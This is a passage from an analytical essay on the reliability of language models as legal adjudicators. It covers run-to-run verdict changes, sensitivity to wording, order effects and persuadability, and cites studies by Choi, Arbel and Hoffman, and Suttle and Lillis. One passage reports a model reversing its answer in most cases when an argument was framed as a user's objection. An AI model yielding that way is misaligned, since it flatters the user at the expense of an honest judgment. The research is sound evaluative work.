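More recent models still change their verdicts, at least outside the law. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as wargame umpires. Players propose actions, and the umpire decides how likely each one is to succeed by setting a target number for the roll of a 20-sided die. Epstein used 378 actions from nine games and kept the die rolls fixed, so an outcome could change only if the umpire moved the target far enough to turn a passing roll into a failing one, or the reverse.

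The amount of variation depended heavily on the umpire's instructions. A second run changed 3 to 6 percent of outcomes when the rulebook supplied a target that the model could only adjust, and 14 to 16 percent when the model set the target itself. Epstein had expected less variation with a rulebook target, since it gives every run the same starting point. Switching models changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same model, and that difference is uncertain because it is based on nine games.

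A legal version of the experiment might compare a rule that gives buyers 14 days to complain with one that gives them a "reasonable time". I expect verdicts to vary more under the second rule, though the wargame cannot establish this.

Repeated ratings of written work disagree at similar rates. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had AI systems rate essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. In a spot check, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna disagreed on 11 of 82 ratings (13 percent), but with so small a sample the true rate could be from about 8 to 22 percent. OpenAI fixes this model's temperature at 1, so part of the variation comes from ordinary sampling. Most of the ratings also used scales of three to five levels, which leave more room for small disagreements than a choice between two parties does.

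### Why changed verdicts gather in close cases

Ayyagari's repeated comparisons of chatbot answers best show how the changes are distributed. The four models did not decide legal cases, so their flip rates of 0.13 to nearly 10 percent are not estimates for legal verdicts. The distribution of the changes is more likely than the rates to apply to legal verdicts.

The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and if a comparison comes out one way in *k* runs and the other way in the rest, *k*(10 − *k*) of those pairs disagree. The flip rate is 9/45, or 20 percent, when one run differs from the other nine, and 25/45, or 56 percent, when the runs split evenly. Among comparisons whose outcome changed at least once, the average flip rate was between 34 and 40 percent for every model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, only about a quarter of these unstable comparisons had a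 single run that differed from the rest, and half were split 3 to 7 or more evenly.

The models differed mainly in how many comparisons were unstable at all. Dividing each model's overall flip rate by its flip rate on unstable comparisons gives the share that were unstable, which was about 0.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same prompts. For these models, most cases were steady and a minority were badly divided. A tribunal that learned only the average flip rate would miss this, because an average of 5 percent could also mean that every case has a small chance of changing.

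Ayyagari treats the unstable comparisons as close calls. This is partly circular, because the evidence that they were close is that the verdicts changed. Ayyagari notes that ambiguous prompts could also be responsible, and one result supports this explanation. Some questions in the experiment were follow-ups, such as a request to revise an earlier answer, but the models did not see the earlier exchange. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lead between two chatbots changed on 7.5 percent of these questions, compared with 5.4 percent of the questions that made sense alone. A case file that refers to a missing exhibit might have a similar effect, which the tribunal could fix by supplying the exhibit.

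Small variations in computation can also change verdicts in close cases. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a system that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. In one of its modes, the verdict is "yes" whenever the probability of yes is at least 0.5. If the variations move each probability by up to 0.02, a case at 0.51 can change from yes to no, but a case at 0.90 cannot. Across five passes over a set of chemistry answers, about 3 percent of Jev's verdicts changed at least once.

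A language model that writes out its reasons has no such visible cutoff, but the same logic applies. In a one-sided case, most lines of reasoning lead to a verdict for the same party, so a different early word rarely changes the result. In the sales dispute, however, the result could change depending on whether the model wrote "delivery" or "notice" early in its reasoning.

### Why the unstable cases are the ones people contest

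Posner and Saran point out that the vast majority of cases settle or otherwise end without a published opinion. Predictable cases are easier to settle, so the disputes that reach a decision are not a random sample. Suppose a buyer claims $10,000 and a decision would cost each side $1,000 in fees. If both sides give the buyer a 95 percent chance of winning, the buyer should accept anything above $8,500 and the seller should pay anything up to $10,500, so they can settle anywhere in between. If the buyer puts that chance at 70 percent and the seller puts it at 40 percent, the buyer wants at least $6,000 and the seller will pay at most $5,000, so they go to a hearing. Such disagreements are much more likely when the case is balanced.

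Cheap adjudication may weaken this filter. If the fees fell to $100 each, even a small disagreement could prevent a settlement, and more one-sided cases would reach the tribunal. A benefits office also has to decide every application, including thousands of routine ones. But people still choose which decisions to challenge, and a losing party has more reason to appeal when the arguments were evenly matched.

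An average flip rate can greatly understate how often appealed verdicts would change. In a hypothetical docket of 1,000 decisions, with roughly the profile of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Ayyagari's experiment, 125 decisions have a flip rate of 40 percent and the rest never change, so the average is 5 percent. If parties appeal 100 decisions, 60 of them from the unstable group, replaying those 100 would change about 24 verdicts, rather than the 5 that the average suggests. A provider that quoted the 5 percent figure would be accurate about the whole docket but would still mislead the people most likely to ask about it.

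### What a matching or differing replay proves

A replay of the bail score that gave a different result was close to proof that something had gone wrong, but when a system is unstable, most mismatches can come from ordinary variation between runs. Suppose two runs disagree 5 percent of the time on average, and someone has secretly reversed 10 of the tribunal's 1,000 recorded verdicts. An auditor replays every case once. The 990 unaltered records produce about 50 mismatches and the 10 reversed ones produce 9 or 10, so only about one mismatch in six points to a reversal. If the disagreement rate were 0.13 percent, the unaltered records would produce about one mismatch, and nearly nine in ten mismatches would point to a reversal.

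Replaying the suspicious cases many times helps, but it cannot recover what the system did on the day.

A claimant's file may record a loss even though the claimant wins 95 of 100 replays. If nobody altered the record, the system produced a loss, which happens about 5 percent of the time. If someone reversed the verdict, the system produced a win, which happens about 95 percent of the time. The recorded loss is therefore about 19 times as likely if the verdict was reversed as if it was not. But if only one record in a thousand is reversed, the odds of a reversal start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 1 to 53, so it is still far more likely that the system produced the loss by chance. An auditor would need other evidence, such as a stored copy of the original output, to show that somebody had changed the verdict.

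The claimant may reasonably object that their complaint is about the bad luck itself. The hundred replays support that objection because they show that the system usually decides this case the other way. They are stronger evidence about how good the decision procedure is than about whether the clerk was honest.

Even unanimous replays leave some doubt. If all 20 replays of a case contradict the recorded verdict, that verdict could still have a probability of up to about 14 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. With 100 unanimous replays, the limit falls to 3 percent. A tribunal that decides 10,000 cases, each with a 1 percent chance of an unusual verdict, will issue about 100 such verdicts even if it records every result honestly.

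A matching replay is also hard to interpret when the auditor doesn't know how close the case was. If the system splits evenly between two parties, half of all replays will match the recorded verdict, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. A hundred matches in a hundred replays are much better evidence that the recorded verdict is the system's normal response to the case, but they don't show that the verdict is right. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 errors about which Jev was especially confident and checked how three language models had rated the same items. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. If different systems can agree on a mistake this often, repeated runs of one system certainly can.

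A mismatch is stronger evidence when the system is repeatable. Perplexity's Decider, another system that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, gave identical verdicts and probabilities on every item they repeated. However, the two runs were only minutes apart, and Perplexity says in its documentation that results occasionally differ. An auditor would want to see identical results over the months that usually pass between a decision and a challenge.

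Statistical audits suffer less from run-to-run variation, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. In Ayyagari's experiment, individual verdicts changed, but no chatbot went from winning overall to losing overall, or the reverse, in any of the ten runs. The canceling can also hide many individual changes. When Epstein replaced the rulebook with a panel of four AI umpires, 40 of the 378 outcomes changed, 24 in one direction and 16 in the other, so the number of successes moved by only 8. Canceling is less reliable in small groups. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and every rerun changed how often it appeared. An auditor comparing how a tribunal treats a small group of claimants would have to rerun the whole set several times before attributing a difference to anything but chance.

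## How rewording a legal question changes the answer

A court can remove run-to-run variation with deterministic inference, but the verdict may still depend on the wording of the case. Suppose the goods in the sales dispute arrived eleven days late. One version of the file says "the seller delivered eleven days late" and another says "the buyer received the goods eleven days after the agreed date". A deterministic system might find for the buyer every time it runs the first version and for the seller every time it runs the second, so rerunning either file alone would not reveal the problem.

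Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answer caused by rewording the question without changing its meaning. It is harder to deal with than randomness because no single wording is the official statement of a case. The bail form had a box for each fact, but with a language model somebody has to write the instruction, describe the facts and summarize the arguments. In the AI Arbitrator, the system summarizes the parties' submissions before it analyzes them. If the parties would have accepted either of two summaries as accurate, neither is a more correct input than the other.

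A tribunal could always use the same template. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, a critique of using language models to interpret legal texts, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) concede that this would make results repeatable. But they argue that every arbitrary choice of this kind makes it harder to show that the result reflects the meaning of the text rather than the choice. A fixed template has some value because every party faces the same one, but a losing party can still ask why the tribunal didn't choose a template under which they would have won.

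### A prenuptial agreement with two filing dates

The legal debate began with a proposal to use language models as evidence of what a contract means. In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) argued that models could estimate the parties' intentions more cheaply than dictionaries and expert testimony, and well enough for many cases. One of their examples was *Famiglio v. Famiglio* (2019), a Florida divorce. The couple's prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage from the wedding to the date either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted.

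Arbel and Hoffman asked an OpenAI model the question and checked the probabilities it assigned to the decisive word. It assigned "second" a probability of about 95 percent, more than 100 times that of "first". OpenAI had since withdrawn that model, so Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the test on a later version, which assigned "first" more than twice the probability of "second".

They then examined other sentences that the later model might have written. When the answer began by referring to "the ___ filing", "first" was twice as likely as "second" to fill the blank. When it began by referring to "the date of the ___ filing", "second" was five times as likely as "first". This resembles the earlier example of "delivery" and "notice", but those words led to different legal arguments, whereas these two sentences differ only in grammar.

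Offering the dates as options A and B did not help. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave option A a probability of 91 percent whichever date it stood for, and Claude 3 Sonnet gave it 96 or 94 percent, depending on the order. But Claude 3 Opus favored the second filing in either order, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o seemed less sensitive to the order. All these models are now several generations old. An auditor can correct for option order by running both orders. Phrasing is harder to correct for because there is no complete list of phrasings to run.

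### From 20 paraphrases to 2,000

Researchers outside the legal field had already found that a single prompt is a poor basis for judging a model. *State of What Art?* (2024) reports tests of 20 models on 39 tasks, with many paraphrases of each instruction. Changing the paraphrase changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

Arbel and Hoffman's first article used five contract scenarios with 20 machine-generated paraphrases of each. If one paraphrase in twenty reverses the verdict, a random set of 20 will include no reversals 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). The legal scholar Jonathan Choi expanded the test to 2,000 paraphrases per scenario; at the same rate, about 100 of those would reverse the verdict. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Choi concluded that the models' judgments were highly sensitive to phrasing, to the choice of model and to the method of extracting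 an answer from the output.

Choi reported how widely the answers spread, but a litigant would care more about how often the verdict changed. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) calculates this from Choi's figures for GPT-4.1. It gives ranges because the same spread can result from different numbers of reversals.

| Scenario in Choi's test | Share of the 2,000 rewordings that reversed GPT-4.1's verdict |
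|---|---|
| Most stable | at most 1.8% |
| Second | at most 3.0% |
| Third | 2–9% |
| Fourth | 31–47% |
| Fifth | 28–52% |

Arbel and Hoffman offer these figures in the models' defense, and the figures for the first two scenarios support it well. In the most stable scenario, two tribunals that each picked a wording at random would disagree about 3.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.018 × 0.982). But in the fifth, they would disagree 40 percent of the time even at 28 percent, the bottom of its range. The pattern is similar for repeated runs, where most cases were steady and a minority were badly divided.

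A defender of these models could also say that all five scenarios come from unusually contested appeals, and that Choi gave general-purpose models shortened facts and did not let them reason before answering. The first point is less reassuring than it sounds, because contested cases are the ones people litigate. The point about reasoning is more important, because a tribunal today would probably use a model that reasons at length, and we can't tell from Choi's figures whether such a model's answers would vary less.

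Arbel and Hoffman also reply that people vary just as much. On everyday questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich, the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer, while three leading models were 19.7 to 24.1 points away. These figures measure distance from average opinion, not how often one person changes their answer when somebody rephrases the question, which is the human equivalent of prompt sensitivity.

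Before counting anything, an auditor has to choose how to extract the model's answers, and Choi found that this choice can affect the result. One method reads the probability of the first token of the answer, for example "yes" or "no". Another asks the model how confident it is. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that in one scenario rewording reversed at least 28 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts by the first method and at most 3.5 percent by the second. They say that this difference makes Choi's results hard to interpret. It also supports Choi's finding, since an auditor could have called the same model stable or unstable on the same question, depending on the method. For a tribunal that issues written decisions, it makes sense to count the verdicts in complete drafts, because those are what the parties would receive.

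### A classifier as the proposed remedy

Kieffaber et al. (2025), who developed an adjudication system called Arbitrus, accept Choi's criticism of language models but say that it doesn't apply to their product. In *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, they recommend a classifier, which assigns its input to one of a fixed set of categories. They report that Arbitrus gave perfectly consistent answers across all the wordings in what they call a "mini-Choi test", and they argue that such consistency is the defining test of a judge. The title of an earlier paper about their system, *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, reflects their commercial interest in this conclusion.

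A classifier avoids some of these problems. It does not generate a long text, so its verdict cannot depend on whether an early sentence in that text mentions "the filing" or "the date of the filing". The method of extracting an answer also matters less, because the output is already a category. But a classifier that receives the case as text could still put two descriptions of the same facts in different categories, and whether it does has to be tested rather than inferred from the type of system.

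A perfect score is stronger evidence of consistency when the test is larger. As with repeated runs, 20 unanimous results from randomly chosen wordings are consistent with up to about 14 percent of wordings reversing the verdict. With 2,000 wordings, the limit falls to 0.15 percent. Consistency also can't be the defining test of a judge, because a program that always finds for the defendant would pass Choi's test with any number of paraphrases.

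### Nine ways to ask whether insurance applies

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested more disputes with fewer versions of each. They asked about 138 insurance contract scenarios in nine formats each. In one scenario, a driver's policy covers car accessories, and an accident damages a GPS device in the car. The question is whether ordinary English speakers would consider the device covered. One format ended with "yes or no" and another with "no or yes". Others asked whether the driver was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or which of two lettered options was right.

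Across 14 open-weight models and GPT-4, small changes in format could lead to very different conclusions. Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of 1,338 American native English speakers who judged the same scenarios. The models' answers correlated moderately at best with the human ones, and for some models only in certain formats. The human comparison is a useful addition to Choi's approach because a model could be perfectly stable and still misjudge how people use a word.

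Some of the nine formats are fairer tests than others. Changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" only reverses the order of the options. But asking whether the model disagrees with the statement that John is not covered involves a double negative, which many people would also get wrong. A tribunal has no reason to write its instructions that way, so an auditor should report the result for each format separately and give most weight to those a court might use. The models also had to answer immediately, as in Choi's test, so these results have the same limitation.

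### Subtracting the model's disagreement with itself

If a model's answers vary from run to run, they will also differ between two wordings, even when wording has no effect. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured run-to-run variation and the effect of wording separately. They studied models that grade text, which researchers call "judges" although the models have nothing to do with courts. The 880 test items cover four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses.

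The researchers give each item to the same model four times, twice with one instruction and twice with another. For the first task, one instruction is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another is "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." They calculate how often the model's answers match when the prompt is identical and how often they match across the two wordings. They attribute the difference between these two rates to wording.

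Suppose the buyer wins with probability *p* under wording A and *q* under wording B. Two runs of A agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and two runs of B with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². One run of each agrees with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The difference is the average of the first two probabilities minus the third, which equals (*p* − *q*)².

| Buyer's chance under A | Buyer's chance under B | Average agreement with itself | Agreement across wordings | Difference |
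|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the two wordings disagree 42 percent of the time because of run-to-run variation alone, and the subtraction removes this disagreement. The other rows show that the measure shrinks quickly when the model is noisy. In the third row, rewording the question lowers the buyer's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, but the measure is only 0.09. The measure is only 0.01 in the last row, even though the rewording changes which party is more likely to win.

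Because of this problem, Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results for models that agree with themselves less than 90 percent of the time. In a pilot they discarded, one wrong setting had made a model noisy enough to hide the whole effect. They also found that a model running inside agent software looked less sensitive to wording than the same model called directly, because its agreement with itself had fallen even further. An auditor of a product like the AI Arbitrator, where other software surrounds the model, could easily mistake this noise for insensitivity to wording. The auditor can avoid this by running each wording many times and comparing the two win rates directly.

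The results cover 25 models from six providers. Rewording reduced agreement by more than run-to-run noise on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss met the researchers' threshold for practical importance. The effect on coherence ratings, the only task that asks for a number on a scale instead of a choice between two answers, was roughly three times the next largest. If the same holds in law, the wording of a case would affect the amount of damages or the percentage of fault more than it affects who wins. Larger models were not reliably steadier than smaller ones in the same family.

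Another study they describe, by Yagubyan, ran each evaluation 50 times and compared the majority outcomes, which removes most of the random variation between runs. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority outcome in a quarter of cases, although the study covered only two models from one provider.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) presents evidence that much of the sensitivity reported elsewhere comes from crude scoring. A program that looks for an exact phrase may mark a correct answer wrong because the model used a synonym. When another language model graded the answers for meaning, the variation between prompts fell substantially. An auditor could make the same error by treating "the claim succeeds" and "judgment for the claimant" as different verdicts. The criticism mostly does not apply to *JudgeSense*, which permits only labels such as "yes", "no" or a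 number. Bellibatlu and colleagues add that using a language model to score answers raises the question of how sensitive that model is.

*JudgeSense* changes only the wording of the instruction, not the material the model evaluates, and this limitation matters more for courts. Its results are therefore relevant to the template a tribunal writes, but they don't show how a model responds when two lawyers describe the same delivery differently.

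### Whether agreement on hidden contract terms answers Choi

Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that no experiment can show that a model's interpretation is correct, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Without such a source, nobody can check which answer is right when two wordings produce opposite ones. The objection would remain even if models were perfectly stable.

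Arbel and Hoffman designed the experiment in their second article partly as a reply. They took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had agreed on, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked a model for the outcome. One hidden clause entitled a talent agency to its commission even if the concert never took place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. They gave the model the rest of the contract and asked whether the agency should be paid after the artist's injury forced a cancellation. They could then mark the answer right or wrong by checking it against the hidden clause.

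Six models ran 20 times each on disputes from three contracts and were right 88 percent of the time. Lawyers were right 59 percent of the time and members of the public 55 percent, with four options to choose from. On another 119 contracts, mostly filed in 2026, the models were right 87 percent of the time. These results answer the objection about ground truth for questions about what the parties agreed. They don't help with whether an eleven-day delay was reasonable, because no hidden clause contains the answer.

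Arbel and Hoffman also cite the agreement between models, settings and prompts as evidence of reliability. This is a much weaker reply to Choi, because the three-contract study didn't test what Choi tested. Its prompts differed mainly in the order of the answer options, and the description of each dispute stayed the same.

Another of Arbel and Hoffman's experiments came closer to testing the effect of rewording. For 145 contracts, they asked in one session whether party A should win and in another whether party B should. The answers were consistent about 85 percent of the time, which they describe as rarely changing. In the remaining 15 percent or so, the answers favored both parties or neither. Some of that inconsistency may be run-to-run variation, which they did not subtract. Still, a tribunal could hardly accept a system whose verdict in one case out of seven might depend on which party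 the question named.

Accuracy in recovering the hidden terms also varied with the type of contract. It was 98 percent for promissory notes, which tend to follow a template, and 61 percent for indemnification provisions, which the parties are more likely to negotiate individually. Choi's scenarios came from disputes in which able lawyers had argued for both readings. A model can be stable on the first kind of question and unstable on the second, and Arbel and Hoffman's own table of reversals contains both.

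Agreement can also come from shared assumptions about what contracts usually say. When the researchers gave only the contract's title and the dispute, the models were still right 68 percent of the time. When they rewrote the contracts to favor the other side, accuracy fell to 60 percent, and Arbel and Hoffman call the models "excessively obstinate". On a follow-up question about the price of surplus bottles, 81 of 84 runs chose the same wrong answer and none chose the correct one. A system that relies on normal commercial practice will give steady answers when the wording changes partly because the text has little influence on it.

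An auditor should therefore test both that harmless rewording doesn't change the verdict and that rewriting a term to favor the other side does. A system that passes only the first test may be ignoring the contract.

Arbel and Hoffman want the parties to submit model outputs as evidence, which the other side can challenge with different prompts. They write that using models to draft decisions is "decidedly not what we recommend", and their evidence would not support it. They also propose "Choice of Model" clauses, in which the parties name a model and a prompting procedure in advance. Such a clause could settle which wording counts, but the answer would still depend on that wording.

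### What a result under one wording supports

A replay needs only one wording, but it has to be the exact prompt, including the instruction, the summaries and the retrieved documents. Retyping or tidying the file would invalidate the test, because the edits might change the verdict.

A result under one wording cannot show how the system decides the dispute itself. Suppose an auditor runs the original file a hundred times and the buyer wins every time. The auditor can report that the system reliably favors the buyer on this text, but has to run other fair statements of the facts before saying that it favors the buyer on those facts. The hundred runs also don't show how the system would decide similar cases written up by other people.

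The auditor could ask lawyers for both sides to approve 20 statements of the case before they see any results, and then run each statement ten times. This would cost about $88, at the earlier estimate of $44 for a hundred runs. The auditor should keep the results for each wording separate, because different patterns can produce the same total. If the buyer wins 70 percent of the 200 runs, every wording may give the buyer about a 70 percent chance, or 14 wordings may always favor the buyer and 6 always the seller. Deterministic inference could make the verdicts repeatable in the first case. In the second, they are already repeatable for any given wording, but they depend entirely on how the file's author worded the case.

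When all 20 wordings agree, the 14 percent limit applies only if they are a random sample of all fair wordings, and nobody knows how to draw such a sample. Paraphrases from a single language model may resemble each other more than two opposing lawyers' wordings would. The lawyers will also choose their words to win, so a changed verdict may sometimes be a proper response to a better argument.

Testing only one wording is least adequate when the auditor wants to know whether a particular fact mattered. In the divorce case, Grimmelmann and colleagues swapped the spouses' names. GPT-4 Turbo's probability of committing immediately to the second filing date was 18 percent with Jennie filing and Mark paying, and 49 percent with the names reversed. The difference could reflect the spouses' sex, but rewording alone had already reversed an older model's answer to the same question. The auditor would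 first need a paraphrase baseline, which is the amount of change that harmless rewording produces in this case.

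## Telling improper sensitivity from a proper response to argument

A paraphrase baseline is useful only if the auditor can tell which changes are harmless. In litigation, the parties write much of the prompt, and they write it to influence the result. Suppose the seller's lawyer in the sales dispute files a revised brief and the verdict changes from favoring the buyer to favoring the seller. The model may be unstable, or the new brief may be better, and the two verdicts alone don't show which.

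Suttle and Lillis trace the problem to two duties of a judge. The first is to be open to persuasion, since the right to be heard means little unless a party's argument can change the judge's mind. The second is to decide independently, which a judge who always sides with the more skillful advocate, or with whoever spoke last, fails to do. A good adjudicator's verdict will therefore sometimes change with the submissions, and the auditor needs a legal theory of which differences in the submissions may affect it.

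### Sorting the changes

| Change to the file | May it change the verdict? | Example in the sales dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Material fact, precedent, better legal argument | Yes, in the direction the law indicates | The seller points to a clause that excuses delays caused by strikes |
| Order of the two briefs, party names, style | No | The software puts the seller's brief first instead of the buyer's |
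| Rhetoric, sympathy | Disputed | The brief describes a family business close to ruin |

Whether a change in the input should affect the answer depends on the legal question. Remorse normally has no bearing on whether a defendant committed a crime, but it often affects the sentence. A change in order can also be ambiguous. A lawyer who opens with the strongest point is using an ordinary skill of advocacy, but the order in which a tribunal's software pastes in the two briefs is not part of either side's argument.

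The first two rows give the auditor an expected result to check against. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) uses both kinds of test on models that pick the better of two chatbot answers. Most of the changes it tests, such as adding a fake citation to the worse answer, should not change the verdict. One test breaks the reasoning in the better answer, which should change it. Like *JudgeSense*, the paper subtracts run-to-run variation. For changes in the third row, an auditor can measure the effect but cannot say how large it should be.

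### How much the advocate matters

Suttle and Lillis measured how much the advocate's quality affects the result. They used 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments, split equally between the two sides of each case. In each trial, a judge model received the facts and one argument per side, each from a different advocate. Suttle and Lillis ran about 24,000 trials with 20 judge configurations, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning.

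The advocates took either side at random, so over many trials the merits of the cases should cancel out. A judge that ignored the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. The measure of persuadability is the distance from that half:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials the two advocates win, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p is 50/200, or 0.25.

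Every configuration was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the more successful advocate won 58 to 70 percent of the time. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time, with a range of 66 to 79 percent for the large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1).

The ideal score is above zero, because a better argument should win more often. A low score may mean that the model holds to its own view of the case, or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score. To find out why, Suttle and Lillis had the judges decide each case without arguments and then showed them a single argument for the other side. GPT-5 nano changed its answer 82 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7 to 11 percent. So GPT-5 nano accepted most arguments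 it received alone, and its choices between two arguments were close to random. An auditor who took its low score as a sign of independence would have given the top rank to one of the worst judges.

In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger reasoning budget changed its answer 11 percent of the time when it received the opposing argument in a fresh prompt. It changed its answer 55 percent of the time when the prompt also included its own earlier answer, so that the argument looked like a user's objection. This is a problem for revising drafts, because a human arbitrator who comments on a model's analysis before the model drafts an award would put it in a position similar to the second.

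### Reversing the order of the briefs

The order of the briefs should not matter, so changing it is a good test of improper sensitivity. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials that had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as opposing advocates, with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The winner changed in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the judge. Three judge configurations tended to favor the party presented first, and five tended to favor the party presented second. The others had no significant preference, but their verdicts changed too.

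Some of those changes would have happened even without the arguments. Suttle and Lillis report how often each model gave its most common answer to a case when it received no arguments. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger reasoning budget, this was 92 percent. Two identical runs would then disagree between 8 and 15 percent of the time, depending on how the less common answers were spread across the cases.

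Reversing the order changed 11 percent of its verdicts, so the order may have had no effect on this model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget, two identical runs would disagree 3 to 6 percent of the time, and reversing the order changed 18 percent of verdicts, so order very probably mattered. The comparison is rough because a case may become closer once both sides have argued it. Repeating the original prompts, arguments included, would have given a better baseline.

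More recent models may do better. Lukassen and colleagues found that five models from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts when two chatbot answers swapped places. However, one of those answers was known to be better, and order could matter more in an appeal that divided the court. Order also affects human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they picked the correct side of a debate 63 percent of the time when it spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second.

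A tribunal can handle order effects with fairly little effort by running every case in both orders and sending it to a person if the verdicts differ.

### Legal content, rhetoric and sympathy

Persuadability is mostly a virtue if stronger advocates win because they find better legal points, but it is much harder to defend if they win because they write better. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these two explanations by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. An advocate with the summary beat the same advocate without it in all eight pairings, with win rates of 51 to 68 percent. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own, but eight out of eight is unlikely to be chance. Legal content therefore seems to matter, though the experiment can't show how much.

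They also asked two law graduates to read 180 pairs of arguments and say which of each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently did, so the models may have been responding to something the graduates did not value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, when guessing would produce about 90, so their ratings provide hardly any human standard for judging the models.

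All four Qwen3 configurations favored the advocate who made more separate arguments, while both Gemini 3 Pro configurations favored the one who made fewer. This difference looks more like a quirk of the models than a legal judgment. A party who knew which model would decide the case could pad or trim its brief accordingly.

The effect of sympathy is even harder to isolate. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. The statement left 68 to 86 percent of decisions unchanged, depending on the model, and made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average. Wu notes that emotional appeals can backfire with human jurors too.

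The statements also contain claims relevant to the verdict. In Wu's sample case, a woman who stabbed her partner says that she is devastated and that he came at her with a bottle. The bottle is relevant to self-defense, so a juror should consider it. To test the effect of emotion alone, an auditor would have to mention the bottle in both versions and change only the expressions of grief. Some of the 14 to 32 percent of decisions that changed in Wu's study may also be run-to-run variation.

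Suttle and Lillis don't say how persuadable a judge should be. They write that whether these models are too persuadable is "ultimately a political question", because it depends on how the justice system should treat people who argue badly. A rule that lets the better-argued case win favors whoever can afford the better advocate, but courts with human judges have always had this problem to some degree.

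### A war crimes appeal with two precedents

Posner and Saran got clearer results by changing things whose legal status is easier to settle. They used the war crimes appeal mentioned earlier, which Spamann and Klöhn had designed for an experiment with human judges. In that case, the trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding atrocities committed by an army he supported. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically toward those crimes.

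Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o case files that differed in the precedent and the defendant. Half the files contained a precedent that supported the conviction, and the other half contained one with the opposite holding, which pointed to reversal. The defendant either expressed deep regret and later worked for reconciliation, or publicly ridiculed the tribunal. They ran each of the four combinations 25 times.

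GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported doing so, and in about three-quarters of runs when the precedent supported reversal. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The human judges, by contrast, favored the sympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on them.

The experiment establishes that the precedent influenced GPT-4o's verdict in the right direction. Posner and Saran describe GPT-4o as applying precedent correctly, which is generous given how often it upheld the conviction against the precedent. They suspect a bias toward upholding, since appeal courts usually uphold the decisions they review. But the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully decline to follow it.

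As in Ayyagari's experiment, the overall pattern was more stable than the individual verdicts. When Posner and Saran later repeated their experiment with the same random seeds, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed, but the effects of precedent and sympathy did not change significantly.

The finding on sympathy is less secure. When GPT-4o's prompt was to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, the defendant's character did affect the answers. It also affected the answers in half of the later tests in which other models read the full documents, once in the reverse direction. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it worked from summaries of the longest documents. But they also report that the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so a difference between the models seems more likely.

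They also concede that remorse might be legally relevant, because a judge could take it as evidence of the defendant's state of mind at the time. If so, even this experiment changes a factor whose relevance is disputed, when it needs to change one that should not affect the decision.

### A car accident between two states

In the second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a much more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann had previously put to 61 US federal judges. A driver injured his passenger, whose pain, disfigurement and similar losses came to $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska has no cap. The accident happened in one of these states, and both people lived in the other. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

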